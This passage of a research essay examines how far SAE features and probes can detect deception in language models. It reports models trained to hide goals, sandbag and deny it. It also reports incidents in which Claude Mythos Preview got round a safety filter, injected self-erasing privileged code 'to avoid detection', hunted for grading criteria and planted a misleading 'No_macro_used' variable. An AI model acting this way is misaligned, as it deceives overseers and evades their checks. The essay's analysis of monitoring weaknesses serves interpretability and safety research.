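These hit rates can fall sharply on other kinds of lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden belief or habit and to deny it. One set of models believed that the user was a woman. Such a model used feminine word endings when asked to translate into French a sentence about a trip to the bakery. When asked directly, it reasoned that it knew the user's gender and then denied knowing. The researchers kept only denials in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief, so these lies are unusually well verified.

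The median balanced accuracy of Apollo's probe (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 to 0.52 on these models. At 0.52, the probe fired only four percentage points more often on lies than on honest answers, so its silence was almost no evidence of honesty. Its AUROC was still 0.75, so the activations contained some information about which answers were lies. However, most of the lies scored below a threshold calibrated on ordinary answers.

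Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies by open models, gave similar results, with probes close to chance in many settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports a worse result in one of these settings, where models falsely claimed not to know how to do something hazardous. For the open model Mistral Small, a standard linear probe trained on other lies had an AUROC of about 0.13, so it usually scored the lies below the honest answers. Silence from a probe like this is therefore slight evidence that the model is lying.

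Some of the poor scores may be due to incorrect labels. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the lies in a related part of Liars' Bench, its judgments differed from the benchmark's labels on 34% of them.

Hopkins and colleagues' fine-tuned detectors also performed poorly on new kinds of lie. They did worst on sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. The paper reports no hit rates at fixed false-positive rates. Qwen3-235B, a large model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning when it was simply asked about the transcript. Where simple questions work this well, there is no need to rely on a silent feature.

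### When a probe fires and the labelled features don't

If a sound probe detects a lie while every feature labelled "deception" stays silent, the activations contain something that distinguishes the lie. The first premise of the argument from silence holds in this case, so the problem must be in the dictionary, the feature or the label.

Moustafa and colleagues trained the same classifiers on the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B and on all 131,072 features of an SAE at the same layer. When the training examples came from the same kind of lie as the test, the average AUROC over four parts of Liars' Bench was 0.77 with either input, so the SAE had kept nearly all the information that the classifiers could use. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor explanation for silent labelled features on lies like these. More likely, the information is spread over features with other labels, as happens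 with splitting or absorption.

That doesn't settle what happened in the game, which used a much smaller dictionary and different lies. But it suggests that anyone who finds the labelled features silent could, with little extra work, train a classifier on all the features and see which ones it relies on. If those features have labels like "quantity fields in structured data", the classifier is probably detecting the subject of the conversation.

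A firing probe can mislead in the same way. Nyoma tried to separate lying from being wrong by comparing a model that had learned the right answers, but gave wrong ones after a trigger word, with a "naive liar" that had learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma measured how widely a response's activations spread beyond their eight strongest directions. The spread was more than twice as large in the model that had learned the right answers, although both models gave the same wrong ones. The comparison controls well for wrong answers, but only one model's prompts contained the trigger word, which could account for part of the difference.

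Nyoma also ran a bluffing game closer to *The Secret Agenda*, in which the model had to invent its own lie. All 35 lies, from two small models, had a larger spread than truthful answers about the same facts. The prompts again differed, with the model told to make the user believe something false in one and to help a teammate in the other. Still, the result makes it somewhat less likely that models represent nothing unusual when they bluff, and so somewhat less likely that the features in DeLeeuw and colleagues' game were accurate when they stayed silent.

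### When the probe is silent too

A silent probe adds to the evidence from silent features, but it may be silent for several reasons. It may simply be a poor detector. Seven of the eight trained models in Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests came from Cooney and colleagues, whose probes had mostly failed. The newer probes reached an AUROC above 0.9 on five of the eight. The lies had left a readable trace all along, and anyone who had treated the earlier silence as evidence of honesty would have been wrong. (Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, and measuring how strongly it leaned towards "yes" or "no", worked about as well.)

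The probe may also have learned to detect something narrower than deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight earlier probes and points out that several "deception" probes are in effect lie detectors, because of how their developers trained them. Such a probe may miss a model that misleads someone with true statements, and Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases.

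The model may also not believe that it is lying. The Bird Labs model promotes the company only to business customers, and behaves like the original model with users on the free tier. When free users asked whether it had this hidden goal, it denied it, and the probe caught only 2% of these denials at a 2% false-positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the denial may not be a knowing falsehood, and the probe's silence may be correct. But the model, with the same weights, still promotes Bird Labs to business customers, so the probe's silence is not evidence that the model lacks the goal.

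The weakest result was an AUROC of only 0.63, on a model trained to do badly at maths questions in English and to deny it. Adding an example of the model's deliberate underperformance to the conversation raised the AUROC to 0.93. The probe could evidently detect this lie once the model had a reason to recognise that it was lying. Without the example, the probe's silence may have accurately reflected what the model believed, even though the model had learned to fail at maths.

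## What a firing feature shows

A firing is often stronger evidence than a silence, since an SAE feature is likely to miss its concept more often than it fires by mistake. Mistaken firings are rare mainly because firings of any kind are rare. In the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, out of about 12 million that ever fired. Each of those 12 million therefore fires, on average, on at most one token in 40,000. If a feature labelled "deception" fires just as a model reports that every test passed, the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, and something in the activations probably resembles what the feature usually responds to.

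A firing somewhere in a long transcript shows much less. Suppose that the probability of deception is 20%, that deception triggers the feature 30% of the time, and that the feature also fires at random on one token in 40,000:

| Length of transcript | Chance of a random firing | Probability of deception after a firing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 2.5% | 76% |
| 10,000 tokens | 22% | 34% |
| 50,000 tokens | 71% | 22% |

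Researchers can avoid most of this problem by checking whether the feature fired at a particular point in the text, such as the sentence that reports the test results.

Real firings cluster in certain kinds of text, though. A "deception" feature may never fire on a million recipes but fire on every page of a fraud investigation. The relevant false-positive rate is therefore the one for honest transcripts that resemble the suspicious one. If the feature fires on half of the honest transcripts in which a model helps fraud investigators, a firing in one of these investigation transcripts can at most double the odds of deception, however rarely the feature fires elsewhere.

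### Reverse inference in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have argued over the same kind of reasoning. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, examines reverse inference, in which researchers infer from activity in a brain region that a person was engaged in a particular mental process. In one study of rats, the striatum was more active when mothers suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

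The argument is that reward activates the striatum and the striatum is active, so there is reward. This isn't deductively valid, because something else might activate the striatum. Poldrack accepts that such an inference can still provide some evidence, and used a large database of imaging studies to estimate how much. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on selectivity, meaning how far the region responds to the inferred process and not to others.

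*When fixing problems kills personal development*, an fMRI study, describes a well-known failure of reverse inference, which means inferring a mental state from brain activity. Early experiments found that a region called the anterior cingulate responds to cognitive conflict, and many later papers treated its activity as a sign of conflict. Researchers then found that mental or physical effort activates the region without any conflict. Some concluded that all reverse inferences are invalid, which the study rightly calls too pessimistic. If conflict makes the activity more probable, the activity is at least some evidence of conflict.

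The strength of the evidence also depends on how probable the process was beforehand, and *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* points out that this probability varies with the task. Activity in a "conflict" region is stronger evidence of conflict during a task that usually produces it. Similarly, when a language model's "deception" feature fires, it should count as stronger evidence of deception if the model had a reason to deceive.

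SAE features have some advantages over brain regions. They are far more numerous and usually respond to narrower content, and a researcher can search billions of tokens to find what else activates them. But a researcher who reads only the label can't make full use of these advantages.

### Sorting the flagged transcripts

Anthropic built a check of this kind into its monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview's training. It used datasets of contrasting pairs to choose which SAE features to watch, and flagged transcripts at the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude-based pipeline then clustered the flagged transcripts. Anthropic discarded the clusters in which the feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Staff reviewed the most concerning of the remaining clusters.

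The sorting step is important because it removes many of the false alarms. If training transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature will flag about 1% of them, however rare the behaviour is. Suppose 100,000 transcripts include 10 real cover-ups. A "concealment" feature would flag about 1,000 transcripts, and even if these included all 10 cover-ups, 99% of the flags would be false alarms. If sorting removed nine tenths of the false alarms and none of the cover-ups, about 109 flags would remain, and about one in 11 would be real. People could read that many transcripts, but too many would still be false alarms to treat a flag as a finding.

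Sorting can also discard real cases. A model might conceal something while reading a document about concealment, or mislead a user during a roleplay.

In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria for scoring its work, which it eventually found. In another, features for stealthy investigation and security bypass fired when the model lacked the tools for a browser task and opened the application finder to run shell commands. The transcript shows what the model did in both cases, so the firing was useful mainly because it helped reviewers find the right passage among a great many.

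A third episode is harder to interpret. The model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while it considered this. Anthropic worried that rewarding the episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral. The worry is reasonable, but the workaround was a valid solution to the task, and the firing doesn't establish that the model thought otherwise. The feature might respond whenever a text justifies departing from instructions.

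### Two permissions workarounds

A passage where a feature fires can show clearly what the model did but leave its attitude unclear. When Claude Mythos Preview tried to get round a safety filter by telling the user to add a blocked permissions setting, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, although the text mentioned none of them. A "policy violation" feature had also fired earlier, when the model first tried to include the setting and when it agreed that the filter was right.

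The verbalizer's descriptions included the phrase "deferring the flag to the user is the right call", which supports Anthropic's conclusion that the features tracked the workaround and not a sense of wrongdoing. Someone who had only the labels would probably conclude that the model knew it was doing something wrong and was hiding it.

This is the best reading of the evidence, but others are possible. The verbalizer's descriptions come from when the filter first blocked the model, while the secrecy features fired later, as it wrote the workaround. The model's attitude could have changed in between. Verbalizers also invent details. The features are good evidence that the model represented its plan as a way round the filter, but much weaker evidence about whether it disapproved.

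The two methods agree better in a second case. An early version of the model needed to edit files it didn't have permission to edit, and found a way to inject code into a configuration file, where it would run with higher privileges. It designed the code to disable itself afterwards, and added a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. As it ran the cleanup commands, features for strategic manipulation fired, and the verbalizer described the action as "cleanup to avoid detection". The model had also called its own approach "sneaky".

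Together, these features make an innocent explanation of the cleanup considerably less likely. But they are less independent than they look, because code that raises its own privileges and then removes itself looks like malware whatever its author intended. It would be useful to compare this case with one where the model writes the same code for an authorised security exercise. If the features fired just as strongly there, they would be responding to the code, and their firing in the original case would be only weak evidence of an intention to hide.

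### Words that activate "reasoning" features

Anthropic found its features by comparing texts with and without a concept, a common method that can easily select features that respond to something else. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by Ma and colleagues, tests this method on reasoning. They compared 64-token excerpts of written-out solutions to problems with excerpts of ordinary web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between the two. In the main experiments, these features differed by an average of 0.68 to 1.04 standard deviations, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

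Inserting a few of the words that most strongly activate a feature into the web text activated 45% to 90% of these features, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. If we count only effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the share in the main experiments was 23% to 66%, which is still high for features that supposedly detect reasoning.

Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 of the remaining features in each main experiment, 248 in total. They had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each feature detected and gave it up to ten rounds to write two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half of the maximum seen on the original reasoning samples. The other was a paraphrase of a reasoning sample that kept the argument but brought the activation below 5% of that maximum. None of the features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.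 Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

The paper's proposed explanation is the sparsity penalty, which sets a feature to zero when the amount along its direction is below λ/2. Suppose a word that recurs alongside some reasoning contributes 1 unit along one direction, while the reasoning itself contributes 0.1 units along each of 100 others. Both contributions have the same total length, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. If λ is 0.4, the word's feature keeps a value of 0.8, but every feature for the reasoning falls to zero. The SAE then represents the word but not the reasoning. The same could easily happen with deception, which takes many forms but often comes with stock phrases.

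These results undermine the label "reasoning" more than they undermine the features as detectors. A smoke alarm would also fail this kind of test, since someone can set it off with burnt toast or stop it from sounding by covering it with a plastic bag. Finding counterexamples doesn't establish the false-positive rate, which depends on how often they occur in ordinary use. Ma and colleagues also leave open that many features might jointly represent reasoning. But anyone monitoring a single feature needs to know whether it detects a state or a phrase, particularly if a model could learn to avoid the phrase.

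### When amplifying a feature suppresses the act

A feature might respond to more than a phrase and still have a different role from the one its label suggests. For example, when Claude Mythos Preview was searching for login credentials, the feature for unsafe and risky code peaked as the model proposed using debugging tools to read a process's memory. One might expect stronger activation of this feature to make the model search more.

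Weakening the feature made the model search less, but so did amplifying it, because the model then refused to continue more often. Anthropic saw this effect at strengths well below those at which steering garbles a model's text. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more likely, and refusals became the main effect only at higher strengths.

Anthropic suggests that amplifying the "unsafe and risky code" feature a little brings the forbidden act to mind, while amplifying it a lot brings on something like guilt. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative and agitated, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. The similarity was slight, with a cosine of 0.13 for those three, although two random directions in a space of 5,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.01. If Anthropic is right, the feature could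 fire strongly just before either an unsafe act or a refusal.

The emotion vectors were related to the model's behavior in ways their labels don't suggest. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, cut them off just before that action, and had the model continue under steering. Adding vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while adding vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless continuations.

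Testing a feature at a single strength can be misleading too. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B that was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the texts that activated it most. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. At the strongest amplification, none did. At half that strength, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of the samples were fully coherent. The label describes what the feature does around its normal level, but it would be a poor guide to the effects of amplifying it.

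### Deception features and claims of consciousness

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) drew a conclusion about consciousness from such labels in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focus, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious at that moment and told it to answer honestly. In each trial they steered two to four SAE features labelled as related to deception or roleplay. The model's answer was yes in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed, and in 16% of 50 with them amplified.

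Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims of consciousness were roleplay, amplifying the roleplay and deception features should have produced more such claims. It produced fewer. They write that, at face value, this implies that models may be roleplaying when they deny having experiences. They don't claim that the models are conscious.

In this argument from silence, the experimenters suppress the deception features and treat the answers the model then gives as more honest. This works only if the features control whether the model itself is being deceptive. If they only represent the concept of deception, suppressing them makes the model use that concept less, without necessarily making it more honest.

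One of the features that Berg and colleagues steered is labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". In DeLeeuw and colleagues' hidden-role game, the same model lied about its party whether a feature with that label was fully suppressed or at its maximum. If suppressing it doesn't stop the model from lying about a fact in the prompt, there is little reason to think that suppressing it reveals the truth about something as obscure as consciousness. The comparison isn't decisive, because the experiments used different prompts and Berg and colleagues usually steered several features together.

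The meaning of "suppression" is also unclear. An SAE feature's value is never negative, but Berg and colleagues suppressed features by adding negative multiples of them. This can push the activations past zero in the opposite direction, which the label doesn't describe.

The paper's best evidence for the labels comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and it scored higher with them suppressed in 28 of 29 categories. This suggests that the features have some broad connection with accuracy. But the test doesn't separate honesty from competence, because a model that repeats a misconception may believe it, and amplification could lower the score by damaging the model's answers in general.

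The consciousness result has other possible explanations. Amplifying "deception" might make a model wary of saying anything dubious, much as amplifying "unsafe and risky code" made Claude refuse. The TruthfulQA result counts against this, since a warier model should repeat fewer misconceptions. Steering might also make a model more willing to make strange claims about itself. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found a general effect of this kind, although steered models were less willing to claim impossible bodily experiences than to report detecting a thought the researchers had inserted. But a general readiness to agree can't easily explain why suppression and amplification had such different effects.

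Berg and colleagues tested some alternative explanations. Steering the features produced no claims of experience after three other kinds of prompt. It also had little effect on whether the model wrote violent or sexual content, so it doesn't seem to weaken safety training in general. They acknowledge that steering could still affect trained denials of experience more specifically. They also note that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as roleplay. The features would then be irrelevant to whether the model's claim was true, because a model can be sincere and still be mistaken about itself.

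### Turning a firing into good evidence

The simplest check is to compare the suspicious passage with honest ones that share its subject, style and vocabulary. Suppose a feature fires on 30% of cover-ups and on 1% of honest transcripts overall, but on 15% of honest transcripts about failed tests. For a report about failed tests, the likelihood ratio is 2, not 30, and a firing raises a 20% probability of a cover-up to 33% instead of 88%. Researchers can also insert words that strongly activate the feature into an honest report, and reword the suspicious passage without changing its meaning. If the firing depends on the wording, it is weak evidence of anything else.

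Causal tests can show whether the feature influenced what the model did. The most direct test reruns the same transcript from just before the act, with the feature weakened, to see whether the model still does it. Researchers need to weaken the feature by several different amounts and compare the results with those of random changes of the same size. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features performed about as well as a trained SAE's features on tests of interpretability, probing and causal editing. Passing such a test may therefore show very little on its own.

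Some researchers define a feature by its effects. Lim and colleagues called a feature a deception feature if steering it changed whether the model revealed a secret. This avoids relying on a label, but it needs similar controls. Their steering added or subtracted five times the feature's original activation, and a change that large could alter an answer for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

Suppressing a feature is not a conclusive test of its role in a behaviour, whether or not the behaviour changes. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026), researchers suppressed a behaviour by holding its features down, then often managed to restore it while those features stayed close to their suppressed values. They did this mostly by using information in the reconstruction error, the part of the model's activations that the features don't capture. The features had influenced the behaviour, but it didn't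 depend on them alone. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features that they could suppress one at a time without harming the model's recipes or instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three, the model wrote placeholders instead of the content. A feature can therefore matter even if suppressing it alone changes nothing, because other features compensate.

Agreement between methods is the strongest evidence when they make different mistakes. If a firing has a likelihood ratio of 30 and an independent method's reading has a likelihood ratio of 5, together they raise a prior probability of 20% to 97%. If both methods respond to the same suspicious phrase, the second reading adds almost no evidence to the first.

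Some agreement will also occur by chance. Anthropic published four transcripts in which both the verbalizer and a linear probe indicated that the model suspected a test without saying so. In one, a simulated user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium on a darknet marketplace. The model refused on the merits, while the verbalizer described a "safety evaluation context". The probe's reading was among its top 5%, but the two methods correlated only weakly overall. If the verbalizer flagged 7% of turns and had no relation to the probe, both would still flag about 35 turns in every 10,000. The examples are convincing mainly because it is sensible to suspect a test in such far-fetched situations.

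Both methods also read the model's activations, so both can detect a concept that plays no part in the model's decisions. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic cautions that a verbalizer's description alone indicates only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

Behaviour can add evidence about whether a model is in the state that a label describes. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used them anyway, and put an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True", at the top of its script. The verbalizer's output described this as a signal to potential checkers, although the model had written nothing about being graded. The variable did nothing in the program, so its purpose was probably to mislead a person or an automated check. Anthropic didn't test whether the model's apparent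 awareness of a grader caused it to add the variable. One way to test this would be to weaken the representation of that awareness, rerun the task, and see whether the model still added the variable.
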